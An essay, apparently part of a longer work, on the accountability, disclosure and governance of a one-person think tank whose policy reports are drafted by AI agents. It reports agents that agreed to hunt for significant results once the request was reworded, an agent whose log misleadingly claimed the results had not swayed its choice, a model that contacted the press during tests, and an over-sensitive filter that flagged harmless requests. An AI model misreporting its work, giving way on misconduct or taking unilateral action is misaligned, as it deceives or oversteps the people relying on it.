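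Before AI, firms had to hire juniors to do routine work, so training them cost nothing extra. Harker (2026), in *Entry-level jobs were actually secret apprenticeships all along*, says in the headline that AI has "cut the subsidy". Zhang (2026), in *The Broken Job Ladder*, builds an economic model of a similar idea. In it, each firm has a fixed amount of routine work, which either juniors or a machine can do, and people become seniors only by doing that work under supervision. Once the machine is cheaper than a junior, the extra cost of employing the junior is the price of training.

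If two AI subscriptions can cover the routine work, training an assistant costs a fellow about $50,000 a year, the difference between employing the assistant and paying for the subscriptions. The trained assistant may then leave for another employer, who benefits without having paid for the training. Many institutions gained from the time Furman's staff spent at the council, as Sahm's list of what they went on to do shows. Such wide benefits are a reason for a government to pay for training, but they give a small think tank an incentive to leave the expense to others.

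According to *AI, Productivity and Apprenticeship*, some researchers spend about as much on AI as a postdoc would cost. They may get more work for the money, but they can hardly say they couldn't afford a junior colleague.

In Zhang's model, firms hire too few juniors and eventually run short of seniors. The proposed remedy is for universities to run short placements that are immediately useful to firms and build students' judgement. The predicted shortage depends heavily on the assumption that routine work is the only way to become an expert. If there is another way, firms could stop hiring juniors for routine work without running short of seniors.

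Wallsten thinks AI could also improve the apprenticeship, though he says he nearly missed this possibility while he and a colleague were working with a new postdoc in the summer of 2026. An assistant who spends a year cleaning data for one study sees one research design succeed or fail. A trainee with agents could run the Calder study with the larger towns as the comparison group, then learn about the bankrupt chain and work out how it affected the estimate. A week later, the trainee could do the same with a different policy. The drafts with planted errors, which the fellow already uses as a test, would also make good exercises.

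This works only if the trainee chooses a design before looking at the agent's and someone experienced explains what went wrong. Sahm agrees with Furman that having junior staff babysit bots all day would waste public money and talent. She adds that an employer chooses how to design the job, and that the President deserves a better council, not a smaller one.

Each report takes 116 hours of the fellow's time, 56 to review it and write its main pages and 60 for the judgement, fieldwork and persuasion described above. If raising money and running the office take 200 of the year's 1,800 hours, the fellow can produce about 14 reports. Spending five hours a week explaining the work to a trainee would use another 225 hours and cut that to about 12.

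A good trainee could eventually take over half of the pharmacy visits and the checking of claims against their sources. This would save the fellow 25 hours a report and raise the total to about 15 reports a year, only one more than the fellow could manage alone, for an extra $50,000. But the organisation would also have a second person who had met the pharmacists and seen how the studies were made, and who might one day be able to replace the fellow.

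## What signing a report commits the fellow to

Vouching for a report means signing it as sound and accepting the consequences if it is not. The fellow vouches for the Calder report without having collected any of the data or written any of the code. A trainee could do half of the checking, but the report would still go out under the fellow's name.

A person is accountable for an error if they could have known about it, could have prevented it, can explain the work when asked, and would lose something if the work were wrong. Someone who could neither have known about the error nor prevented it is only a convenient person to blame. If the signer loses nothing when a report is wrong, the signature gives readers little reason to trust the report.

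### Could the fellow have known?

The fellow should have known about an error in the Calder report if a careful person would have found it in the time that such a report deserves. This standard is more useful than asking whether the fellow could have known, because every file is in the replication package and so in principle any error would count. Counting every sale of a pharmacy as a closure clearly meets the standard, since the definition is three lines long and the fellow approved it. So does missing the bankrupt chain, which one phone call to a pharmacist would have revealed. A faulty line deep in a cleaning script may not, unless the second model's estimates disagreed and the fellow ignored the difference.

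The time a report deserves can't depend on how busy the fellow is. A fellow who publishes 100 reports a year is responsible for choosing to publish that many, even if nobody could have checked them all.

An expert can read a draft closely and still miss problems. The economist Joshua Gans normally tests his theory papers by working back and forth between the mathematics and his intuition. In *Reflections on Vibe Researching*, he recalls that AI led him to pursue more general results, for which this habit no longer exposed overclaiming. Referees caught the problem, but usually only one of them each time. This gives the fellow more reason to find another outside reader than to read the draft a third time.

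### Could the fellow have prevented it?

This is the easiest condition to meet under stage approval, because the fellow can refuse to publish the result of a model's mistake, even though they can't prevent the mistake.

Automatic publication changes what the person in charge is accountable for. Furman cannot stop a particular bad note from appearing on Econvitals, but he chose the system and can switch it off. He is therefore accountable for how often the notes are wrong, and for correcting them, more than for failing to catch any single mistake.

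Deadlines can weaken the condition too. A fellow who will lose a grant by missing Calder's April vote still has the power to hold the report back, but may not feel able to use it.

### Can the fellow explain the work?

Agents' work can be hard to explain even when it is good. World Bank researchers gave agents the test they use to hire research assistants, and the agents scored between 77 and 81 percent. But the agents' code was complex and the reasons for their analytical decisions were unclear, according to *AI is writing more research code Who is reviewing it?* (Singh, Reyes Retana Torre and Jones, 2026).

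If a fellow asks an agent in May why it dropped eleven pharmacies in February, the agent will give a fluent answer, but it may have composed that answer on the spot. Even a log from the time can mislead, as when GPT-6-Luna wrote that the results had not influenced its choice of finding. The fellow can vouch more confidently for choices they approved before seeing the results, for reasons they wrote down.

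If a legislator asks "Why did you compare us with bigger towns?", the fellow should be able to answer immediately. But nobody can reasonably expect the fellow to explain every line of code from memory, so "I'll check and write to you tomorrow" is a fair answer to a question about how the script handles a pharmacy that moved across the street.

### Does the fellow pay for mistakes?

A fellow whose report turns out to be badly wrong could lose funding, invitations to testify and the trust of officials. Colleagues at a large institute would share the damage, but here the fellow's reputation and the organisation's are almost the same.

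An error embarrasses the fellow only if someone finds it. Suppose one report in twenty has a serious error and outsiders find a quarter of those errors. At 14 reports a year, the fellow would be publicly embarrassed about once every six years (14 × 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.175 a year), which is too rare to keep anyone careful. If publishing the code and paying a reward for each serious error raised the share that outsiders find to three quarters, it would happen about every two years. That would be unpleasant for the fellow, but it would give readers more reason to trust the signature.

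Professors have long delegated work and signed papers built on code they never read. But a human assistant who merged the wrong files could answer questions about the mistake, would be embarrassed by it, and might admit it before anyone asked. An agent has no career to damage, so the fellow who signs the report bears all the consequences of the agent's mistakes.

### Three real signatures

Economists often write in a footnote that any remaining errors are their own, mainly to protect the people they thank. Wallsten's broadband report has a version of this on its title page: "I am solely responsible for any errors." His next study repeats the sentence after thanking two people at NBER and stating what Claude and ChatGPT did, so his promise to answer for errors also covers mistakes the AI made.

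He is well placed to make that promise for the broadband study. He controlled the design, so he could have stopped the report and can explain it, and his long record on rural subsidies gives him a reputation to lose. He meets the knowledge condition least well, because he read only some of the code, but he is open about that, so readers can judge how much the promise covers.

Jason Furman posts the papers from Paperwright under the byline "By Claude", with a warning that they are unverified and not his views, so he is declining to vouch for them. He remains accountable for posting them and for the accuracy of the warning, but not for a paper's finding about household electricity prices. This suits an experiment, but it would be a poor way to advise a legislature because it leaves the checking to the reader. The warning may also get lost, for example if an election ad cites "a paper from Jason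 Furman's website" without mentioning it.

At the AI Conformity Institute, only the Council's models sign the reports. The institute's *The Council of Thinkers* calls these models "Fellows" and says there are ten, but names only seven. Under the heading of accountability, the institute promises to publish all its data and give the public a forum to challenge the reports. It accepts responsibility for the integrity of the process but doesn't mention whether the conclusions are right.

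Publishing the whole record, which many think tanks don't do, helps outsiders find mistakes and reconstruct how the models reached a conclusion. But a model questioned about the report a year later would have to read that record like anyone else. The founder could fix much of this problem by reviewing the report in detail and adding his own name to it.

### What journals and engineers require

Many medical journals follow rules set by the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which added a section on AI in January (ICMJE, 2026). According to the ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, chatbots can't be authors because they can't be responsible for a work's accuracy, integrity and originality. Human authors are responsible for the parts that AI produced and must disclose how they used AI.

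The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, takes the same position. Its statement, reposted as *Authorship and AI tools*, adds that software isn't a legal entity, so it can't declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement.

These rules would remove the models' names from the Council's reports, but they don't automatically qualify the fellow as an author of the Calder report. Under ICMJE's criteria, an author must contribute substantially to the research, write or critically revise the text, approve the final version and agree to answer for the work. ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* also says authors should know which co-author is responsible for each part. The fellow has no co-authors, so they are responsible for every part. Some journals, including the BMJ, also ask for a guarantor, a named person who accepts full responsibility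 for the study, had access to the data and controlled the decision to publish. The fellow could meet that standard, provided they look at the data as well as having access to it.

Architects face a similar division between making something and answering for it. In *From the director*, Wozniak (2026) recounts a leader in that field telling her that architects design buildings and take accountability for their safety, and that AI was rapidly contributing to the design. Wozniak, who directs an institute at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, argues that accountability for research belongs to researchers and the organisations that support them. In a think tank with one fellow, the organisation adds little backing beyond the fellow's own.

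American engineers work under a stricter rule called responsible charge. State laws generally let a licensed engineer seal plans only if that engineer directed or personally supervised the work. The National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics forbids members to sign plans in subjects where they lack competence, or plans not prepared under their direction and control. In a 1986 case, the society's ethics board found that a chief engineer had acted unethically by sealing plans without checking them in detail. He had too many projects to review them all, and he trusted the people he had hired.

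The fellow's position is close to that engineer's. The board would not have accepted confidence in good agents or a busy schedule as an excuse. To meet the engineers' standard, the fellow would have to direct the Calder study while it was under way, by approving the definitions, the plan and the results, and then check the work in detail. The fellow would also need expertise in the subject, so a housing specialist couldn't sign a study of kidney dialysis.

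Typing one line, receiving a finished paper and reading it carefully would not count as responsible charge, even if the paper were flawless. The reason for this rule applies to policy reports as well as engineering, even though a bad regression doesn't make a bridge collapse. A reviewer can't see every option a designer rejected, or every regression an agent tried, by looking at the finished work. Some states let an engineer take over another's plans after thoroughly reworking the calculations and accepting full responsibility. A fellow could adopt an unattended paper in the same way, but would lose much of the time the unattended run had saved.

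### The European labelling rule

In the European Union, human review also affects whether a think tank has to label its reports. Article 50(4) of the AI Act requires organisations to clearly label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. These include public administration, public health and economic policy, so the rule covers nearly everything a think tank writes. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms that the article has applied since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, though authorities can take a small organisation's size into account.

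No label is necessary if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing the text and either a human has reviewed it or an editor has exercised control over it. In guidelines from July, the European Commission (2026) defines human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. The review must at least include fact-checking. A spell-check, a quick approval, a review by another AI system or a written policy that nobody applies isn't enough. The organisation must also publish a name and contact details for whoever holds editorial responsibility, and the name can be a job title or the organisation's own.

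In Europe, the labelling exemption lapses if AI makes a substantive change after the human has signed off, which could easily happen at a think tank run with agents. If the fellow approved the Calder report on Friday and an agent rewrote the summary on Sunday to make it clearer, the think tank would have to label the report or review it again. The fellow should therefore sign one specific file, record its digital fingerprint, and let no agent edit it afterwards.

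The guidelines don't specify how much of a text a human must fact-check, though automated review doesn't count. The fellow checks 100 of the Calder report's 440 claims by hand and leaves the other 340 to agents, and it is unclear under the guidelines whether that is enough. A fellow who wants to be safe can label the report, which has almost no downside.

The exemption also doesn't cover everything that makes someone accountable. It requires review and the authority to reject a text, but the reviewer doesn't have to be able to explain the study later. It also lets a reviewed report go out with no mention of AI, which ICMJE would not allow. The three sets of rules give different answers when the fellow's involvement changes:

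| How the fellow worked | ICMJE authorship | Responsible charge | EU exemption from labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved each stage and reviewed the draft in detail | The fellow is the author and discloses the use of AI | Met | Met |
| Typed one line and reviewed the finished paper in detail | Doubtful, since the fellow did little of the research | Not met | Met |
| Typed one line and published the paper unread | Nobody qualifies as an author | Not met | Not met, so the paper needs a label |

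The labelling rule covers only published text, so it does not apply to private advice. The European Commission gives a consultant's AI-edited advice to a client as one example. The rule would presumably not cover a fellow's confidential memo to a minister either, though the memo might influence a decision more than any public report. The fellow should still disclose the use of AI in such a memo.

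### Defamation and negligent advice

A signature can also expose the fellow to a lawsuit, although the rules vary by country. An obvious danger is defamation, a false statement that damages someone's reputation. If the Calder report wrongly accuses a pharmacy chain of claiming grants for closed shops, the think tank has published the accusation, and blaming the agent is unlikely to help.

In the United States, a public official who sues for defamation usually has to show that the publisher knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. A private person generally has to show only carelessness. Under the rule for officials, a fellow who checked nothing may be safer than one who saw an agent's warning and ignored it. The sensible precaution is to check by hand every damaging claim about a named person or company, wherever it appears in the report.

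Being sued for negligent advice is a smaller risk for a public report. American and English courts generally limit such claims to people whom the adviser expected to rely on the advice for a particular purpose. A pharmacist who reads the report and sells her shop at a loss would probably have a weak case. A health department that pays the fellow to advise on its budget would have a stronger one, and might also demand its money back under the contract, as Australia's government did with Deloitte. For most reports, the fellow's reputation is more at risk than their savings.

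### The moral crumple zone

Even with the four conditions and a signature, the arrangement could still be unfair to the fellow. In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a "moral crumple zone", in which a human takes the blame for an automated system that the human barely controlled, protecting the system's reputation. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

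One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little experience of flying by hand at that altitude, lost control. Much of the coverage focused on pilot error. Elish points out that automation had left the pilots out of practice, and that they then had to take over at the worst moment.

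A fellow could end up in much the same position. Automation bias makes it hard to stay alert through hundreds of correct claims, and the fellow may get no warning before the decision that matters. If the report fails, the newspapers will name the fellow, and probably not the company that built the model.

Nobody assigned the fellow to this role. The fellow designs the workflow, decides how many reports to publish, takes the credit for them, and can refuse to sign, so signing is a choice to vouch for the report. A pilot who takes the blame for an autopilot is in a very different position, because the pilot doesn't design the autopilot or decide how many flights the airline runs.

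This reply works for a fellow who has those powers, but consent alone doesn't give the fellow them. Suppose a foundation hires a fellow, sets a target of 100 reports a year and allows 1,000 hours for reviewing them. In the ten hours available for each report, the fellow could check 100 claims and do nothing else. The fellow may have accepted the job willingly and still be a crumple zone. Whether a fellow can refuse such a target depends partly on the board and the funders.

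The fellow who signs a report also answers for errors that are not the fellow's fault. If a model had a hidden defect that no reasonable check would have found, the company that made it deserves much of the blame. The fellow still owes readers a prompt correction, because they relied on the fellow's name and have no relationship with the company.

### A test before signing

The fellow can test the four conditions by spending half an hour with someone who had no part in the study. The fellow keeps the laptop closed and answers these questions:

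- What did you find, and what result would have made you write the opposite?
- Why is this a fair comparison, and who would disagree?
- Which choices move the estimate most, and did you make them before seeing the results?
- Which parts has no human read?
- What was the best objection you rejected, and why?
- When did you last have the chance to stop this report, and what would stopping it have cost you?
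- If it is wrong, whom will you tell, and what will you lose?

A poor answer to the second question should stop publication. If the answer to the fourth is long, the fellow may only need to narrow the report's claims, or publish it unsigned in a separate, clearly labelled series, like DARA's papers at iNNOV8. Publishing separately is only honest if the think tank doesn't quote those papers to legislators as its own findings.

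### What to disclose

Disclosure of AI use is still uncommon in economics. Wallsten found that about one in twenty recent NBER papers discloses it. In NBER's methods series, 8 of 28 papers in 2026 disclosed using AI, mostly for drafting and coding. Some of the other authors presumably used it without mentioning it.

Think tanks are starting to write their own rules for using AI. On Think Tanks' *Building AI trust infrastructure for think tank research* (2026), a view from China, recommends that these rules cover which tasks may use AI, which data staff may enter, how to log the work, and who is accountable for it. The article points out that the same AI output can serve as a lead, a draft, a piece of evidence or a conclusion. A log should record which one it was, because an unverified lead can easily be treated as evidence in a later draft.

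DARA's first paper, as On Think Tanks describes it, sorts the work into three zones. In the first, AI may do bounded, mechanical tasks while the researcher keeps control of the analysis. The second covers more substantive work, which needs closer oversight and explicit disclosure. AI should not replace humans in the third, which includes collecting primary data, convening people and arguing about values.

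Most of the Calder study falls in the second zone. The third zone would rule out having an agent phone every pharmacy to ask when its lease ends. That seems too strict for a factual question, as long as the agent identifies itself as AI. The third zone makes more sense for the recommendation, where someone has to decide what a rural pharmacy is worth. On Think Tanks also suggests using AI-written drafts only if a named researcher can defend every analytical claim in the final version. The fellow can meet that condition without personally checking every number.

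Some journals require much more detail. PJOHNS's *Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the policy of a Philippine surgical journal, requires authors who use AI for analytical work to describe that use in the abstract as well as the methods, and to give the full prompt, the date and time, and the tool's version. Reporting all this is practical for one question to a chatbot, but agents may exchange thousands of messages during a study, so the fellow can publish the commission in full and put the rest in the replication package.

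The statement should also cover financial ties. Schwartz and colleagues disclose on their title page that they used language models for the analysis and writing, and that Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic. A think tank that accepts free credits from an AI company should mention them, particularly in a report on AI policy.

A statement that only says "we used AI responsibly" gives readers nothing to check. The one for Calder could go directly after the summary:

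> I chose the question, the comparison towns and the threshold of 3 closures, and I wrote the five pages of findings and advice. Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, collected and cleaned the data, ran the estimates and drafted the other chapters. Codex, made by OpenAI, recomputed the estimates with its own code. I approved the definitions and the analysis plan before any agent opened the closure records from 2024 onwards. I checked all 40 claims in the first five pages against their sources, and a random 60 of the 400 elsewhere. Only AI agents checked the other 340. I read the code behind the main estimate, but no person has read the rest. I departed from the plan once. After I had seen the first results, a pharmacist told me that a chain had gone bankrupt in 2024, and I removed its shops from the comparison towns. The appendix gives the estimate with and without them. The replication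 package contains the commission, the plan and the model versions, but not the health department's payment records, which are confidential. I pay for subscriptions from both AI companies and have no other ties to them. The summary names the study's funder, who did not see the report before publication. I am responsible for the whole report, including the parts that AI produced. If you find an error, please write to me at the address on the cover. I will publish a correction and send it to every member of the health committee.

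## Governing an organisation that depends on one person

The Calder statement ends with a promise to correct any error, and only the fellow can keep it. But the fellow may be ill when the error comes to light, or may not want to admit it. At a larger institute, a colleague could take over from a fellow who was ill, or object if the fellow didn't want to admit the error. A think tank with one fellow has to arrange for both situations in advance.

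### What colleagues do without a plan

In an ordinary office, much of this protection exists without anyone planning it. A researcher reads a colleague's draft and asks why the comparison towns are so large. An assistant told to delete an awkward result can refuse, and can go to the board or a newspaper if the boss insists. When the author of a study resigns, someone else knows where the files are and which official to call.

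Agents make good second readers and keep fuller files than most people do. They can also argue hard against a study, but only when the fellow asks. But an official who spoke to the fellow in confidence has no particular reason to trust whoever inherits the files.

Agents are least reliable at refusing improper requests. The two coding agents that said hunting for significant results was misconduct went ahead once the prompt described the hunt differently, whereas a human assistant would have remembered the first request. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 sometimes went further than refusing and emailed the authorities or the press, in tests that confronted it with serious wrongdoing and encouraged it to act boldly. A fellow could prevent this by not giving the agent an email account.

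An agent is a weak check on the fellow who configured it, because the fellow writes its instructions, chooses what it sees, reads its findings first and can run it again. Suppose a reviewing agent has a one in four chance of passing a weak study. If the fellow runs it five times, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76 percent. This can happen even when the fellow is honest, because it is easy to believe that the fifth run had the right prompt. A checking agent becomes more independent only if someone else controls its instructions and receives its findings.

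Adding more agents has limited benefit because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine AI judges on 1,000 items and found an average correlation of 0.391 between two judges' errors, where 0 would mean no relationship. By a standard formula, the panel was equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. A thousand judges with the same average correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

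Better models or a different kind of judge may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one of the models built specifically for making decisions. Human colleagues also share blind spots, especially if they went to the same graduate schools, but they can object without being asked. None of these studies measured the blind spots that human colleagues share.

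### Donors and findings

Colleagues have not kept donors' interests out of think tanks, but they have sometimes made a conflict visible. In 2017 the New America Foundation parted with Barry Lynn, who ran its programme on monopolies, after he praised a European fine against Google. Google, its chairman Eric Schmidt and his family's foundation had given New America more than $21 million since 1999. New America denied that Google had influenced the decision and blamed Lynn's conduct as a colleague. Whoever was right, Lynn's side became public because there was a team that could leave and talk about it. If a lone fellow softened a finding to keep a grant, there would be no colleague to report it.

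The Signal (2025) describes another case at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. One text called for the US government to impose specific punishments on Saudi Arabia, but the statement the centre published only recommended "additional steps to reassess" the relationship. The United Arab Emirates, a Saudi partner, was among the centre's top donors. The Signal leaves open whether this was a coincidence.

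Two versions of a text are better evidence of donor influence than a position that suits a donor. Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine published by the Quincy Institute, points out that the Center for Strategic and International Studies promotes the "Golden Dome" missile shield, which would benefit military contractors that fund think tanks. But a contractor may give to an institute because its analysts already favour missile defence. In that case the money affects which analysts can afford to keep publishing, but not what they write.

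Readers often can't investigate even that much. The Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026) covers the top 75 American foreign policy think tanks, about 40 percent of which disclose no donors. The others reported over $25 million from foreign governments and $7 million from Pentagon contractors in 2024. Quincy, itself a think tank and a critic of the war, suggests that this money might explain why so many institutes supported the war. Its data can't establish that for several of the institutes it names, such as the American Enterprise Institute, because they disclose no donors.

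*Who Funds You?* (Linares, 2022) presents openDemocracy's grades for the funding transparency of British think tanks, last updated in March 2024. The Institute for Fiscal Studies has an A, the Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA) a D and Policy Exchange an E. American tax filings contain some of the missing information. *US funding for 'Tufton Street' think tanks up 29%* (Geoghegan, 2026) reports that donations to the IEA's American arm rose by 160 percent in a year, and those to Policy Exchange's by 74 percent.

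On Think Tanks' *Do US think tanks have a financial disclosure problem?* points out that think tanks, unlike journalists, have no shared ethics codes, so each one sets its own rules. The fellow could publish every gift above $1,000 with its date, amount and purpose, and state beside each report who paid for it.

### One cheap institute or ten

If a single-fellow think tank costs $200,000 a year, most of it the fellow's pay, a thousand subscribers paying $200 each could support it. None of them would have any influence over its findings. An institute with a staff of 100 could not fund itself this way.

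One foundation could cover the fellow's whole $200,000 budget with a single grant, which would take much less of the fellow's time than raising money from several donors, but the fellow would lose all funding if that foundation left. An institute with a $20 million budget could lose a $200,000 donor with little effect. Independence depends more on the largest donor's share than on the total, so the fellow might cap any one donor at a quarter of the budget and keep six months' costs, or $100,000, in reserve. If the largest donor then left over an unwelcome finding, the reserve would cover the missing $50,000 a year for two years.

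The low price also appeals to donors. For $2 million, someone who wants to end rural subsidies could fund ten such institutes, each run by a fellow who already doubts that subsidies work. The donor wouldn't need to dictate a conclusion. A legislator who received ten reports that mostly agreed might take them for a consensus, even though they agreed because the donor had picked fellows who shared a view. The reports would probably also share some mistakes if all ten institutes used the same models and public data.

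Accusations of this kind already circulate. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, reports that allies of Anthropic back several organisations that warn about AI's dangers. Shared backers are worth knowing about and may explain why a group can afford to exist, but they don't show that its warnings are wrong or coordinated.

Some sponsors publish without an accountable fellow. In August 2026 the Hanover Institute for Public Policy appeared online with reports defending Israel. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* describes it as the work of an American advertising firm, paid for by Israel and apparently aimed at the chatbots that read the web. It published 124 reports in nine days, according to The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* (2026). At 14 reports a year, the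 Calder fellow would need almost nine years to publish as many. The Hanover reports had no bylines, only a small disclaimer at the bottom of the page, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026).

The International Burke Institute used the names of real experts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* describes the institute's website as a collection of copied and misattributed academic work, promoted through ChatGPT accounts that originated in Russia. One listed author learned of it only when Fortune called her, and other listed experts had died before the institute existed (Fortune, 2026). The institute rejects the charge that it isn't a legitimate think tank. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* describes the institute's reach as unremarkable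 but its infrastructure as substantial.

At first glance, a sham think tank looks like an honest fellow's organisation because both have a new name, a tidy website and more reports than one person could write. The fellow can distinguish the organisation with evidence that is harder to fake, such as a working phone number, a list of donors, and reviewers who will confirm that they read the report.

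### Depending on an AI company

The fellow also depends on suppliers, who can change or withdraw a model during a study. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using them, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Access returned on July 1, though Mythos remained limited to approved organisations.

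In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, a newsletter written during the ban, Council on Foreign Relations president Froman began by noting that he had worked without Fable's help, "not that I had any choice in the matter". The Council has plenty of people who can write a newsletter, but a think tank with one fellow has fewer ways to keep working when it loses access to a model. Even so, the ban covered only the two newest models, so the fellow could have returned to an older one.

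Conner (2026) pointed out in October, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, that the administration still hadn't published its framework for AI models. Outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered, and a fellow can't plan around rules that aren't public.

When the model returned, Anthropic's new filter flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It notified users each time, but an agent working overnight might receive the notice when nobody is there to read it. The run log therefore needs to record which model answered each request. Otherwise, the fellow might not know that two models had worked on a study.

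Sometimes a supplier limits a model without notice. At launch, Anthropic secretly made Claude Fable 5 give weaker answers to some requests about building advanced AI. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the company reversed this within about a day and apologised. Although Anthropic had estimated that the limits would affect 0.03 percent of traffic, they are a good reason to have a second company's model recompute the main results.

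A second supplier doesn't remove the risk entirely. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in the same weeks the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A downloaded open-weight model is a sensible last resort, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Even a weaker model could finish a table or check a correction.

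Think tanks also study AI companies, and increasingly receive money from them. In August, *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (Chalfant, 2026) reported that OpenAI would give 14 projects a total of $1 million, plus up to $1 million in credits for its models. Recipients included the American Enterprise Institute, the Tax Foundation and the Progressive Policy Institute. The cash averages about $71,000 a project, which is minor for a large institute but more than a third of this fellow's budget.

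Epoch AI, which studies AI's progress, says in *Support Us* that it receives funding from large AI companies, including Google. Such disclosure doesn't solve every problem. If Claude drafted a report that criticises Anthropic, the report would pass through Anthropic's servers, and switching to OpenAI would give the job to a competitor's model. The fellow could instead draft that report with an open-weight model run in the office, and choose a reviewer with no ties to either company.

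### A minimum structure

The prices below are assumptions for a think tank that publishes 14 reports a year on a $200,000 budget.

| Part | What it protects against | Cost per year | Fellow's extra hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board of three | A fellow who won't correct an error or step down | $6,000 | 40 |
| One paid outside reviewer per report | A weak design that no agent questions | $21,000 | None beyond the time already set aside |
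| Published funding | Pressure that readers can't see | Almost nothing | 8 |
| Corrections log | Silent changes and ignored complaints | Almost nothing | 12 |
| Archived runs | Lost or altered evidence | $600 | 7 |
| Two AI suppliers | A changed or withdrawn model | $4,800 | 5 |
| Named successor | Illness, death or departure | $9,600 | 24 |

This comes to $42,000, about a fifth of the budget, and 96 hours, which would reduce the year's output from about 14 reports to 13. That is a lot of money for an organisation whose main attraction is its low cost. A fellow who can't raise it could halve the reviewers' bill by publishing seven reports instead, but should be reluctant to drop the reviewers altogether.

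The board needs the power to dismiss the fellow and to publish a correction over the fellow's objection. A board of three friends whom the fellow picked and can replace at will has neither power in practice. Members should serve fixed terms and choose their own replacements, and no donor or donor's employee should have a seat. The website should list the board's email address so that a reviewer or a health official can report misconduct without going through the fellow.

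The think tank pays reviewers $1,500 a report, enough for about 15 hours at $100 an hour. The fellow may suggest names, but the board appoints reviewers for two years and must approve any dismissal. A reviewer who still disagrees can publish a one-page dissent in the report. This restores some of the challenge that an argumentative colleague used to provide, although a reviewer who spends 15 hours on a study will miss things that a colleague down the corridor would have noticed.

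An archive should hold the commission, plan, data, code, prompts, model versions and every output, in storage that the fellow can add to but can't edit. A board member should hold the second key to it. The outputs need saving because the supplier may have retired the model by the time anyone asks about the study. The code will still run without the model, and any table the model produced from scanned records will still be in the archive.

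The successor might be a university economist who is paid $800 a day for 12 days a year to read reports and meet the main officials. The board gives this person written authority to suspend a report when the fellow is absent. It also puts the bank account and AI subscriptions in the organisation's name, and asks the health department to include the successor in its data agreement. Otherwise, when the successor takes over, nobody could be legally allowed to open the files.

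### An error found while the fellow is ill

Suppose the fellow publishes the Calder report in mid-March 2027 and goes into hospital a week later. The report finds that the grant prevented 4.8 closures per 100 pharmacies a year, with a 95 percent range of 3.1 to 6.5. The whole range is above the threshold of 3, so by the commission's rule the grant worked. The legislature votes in mid-April.

On Monday 29 March, a graduate student who has downloaded the replication package writes to the address on the cover to report an error. The script used 2020 populations to determine which towns were eligible for the grant. Nine of the towns it counted as eligible had grown past 5,000 people before the grant began and never received it. These towns were thriving and few of their pharmacies closed, but the study attributed this to the grant.

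In an organisation with only a fellow and some agents, this message would wait in the fellow's inbox. An agent could confirm the mistake within an hour but would have no authority to tell the committee. If it had that authority, anyone who wrote a persuasive email might get a sound report withdrawn two weeks before a vote.

Here, the address also forwards to the successor and the board's chair. On Monday afternoon the successor has Claude rerun the archived code with the nine towns moved to the comparison group, while Codex makes the same correction with its own code. Both get 4.1, with a range of 2.3 to 5.9. The range now includes 3, so the result is inconclusive.

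The successor spends Tuesday checking the nine populations by hand against the public census figures, and asks the outside reviewer to look for any other town on the wrong side of the cutoff. That evening the chair puts a notice at the top of the report and emails the committee to say that the report's main finding is under review. The chair does this before the correction is finished because a committee member may quote the old number on Wednesday.

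On Friday the organisation publishes the corrected report and logs the old and new estimates, the cause, the student's name (with her permission) and the dates. The successor signs the correction and states which parts of the study they checked, because they can't vouch for visits to pharmacists that they never made. The original stays available, marked as superseded. The chair tells the study's funder at the same time as everyone else, and doesn't ask for approval.

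The fellow comes home in May and disagrees, recalling that two of the nine towns did receive the grant under an exemption that a health official had mentioned on the phone and nobody had written down. The successor asks the department for the exemption letters, reruns the estimate with those two towns restored, and gets a range of 2.6 to 6.1. The result is still inconclusive. The log now has a second entry, and the fellow starts putting notes of phone calls in the archive.
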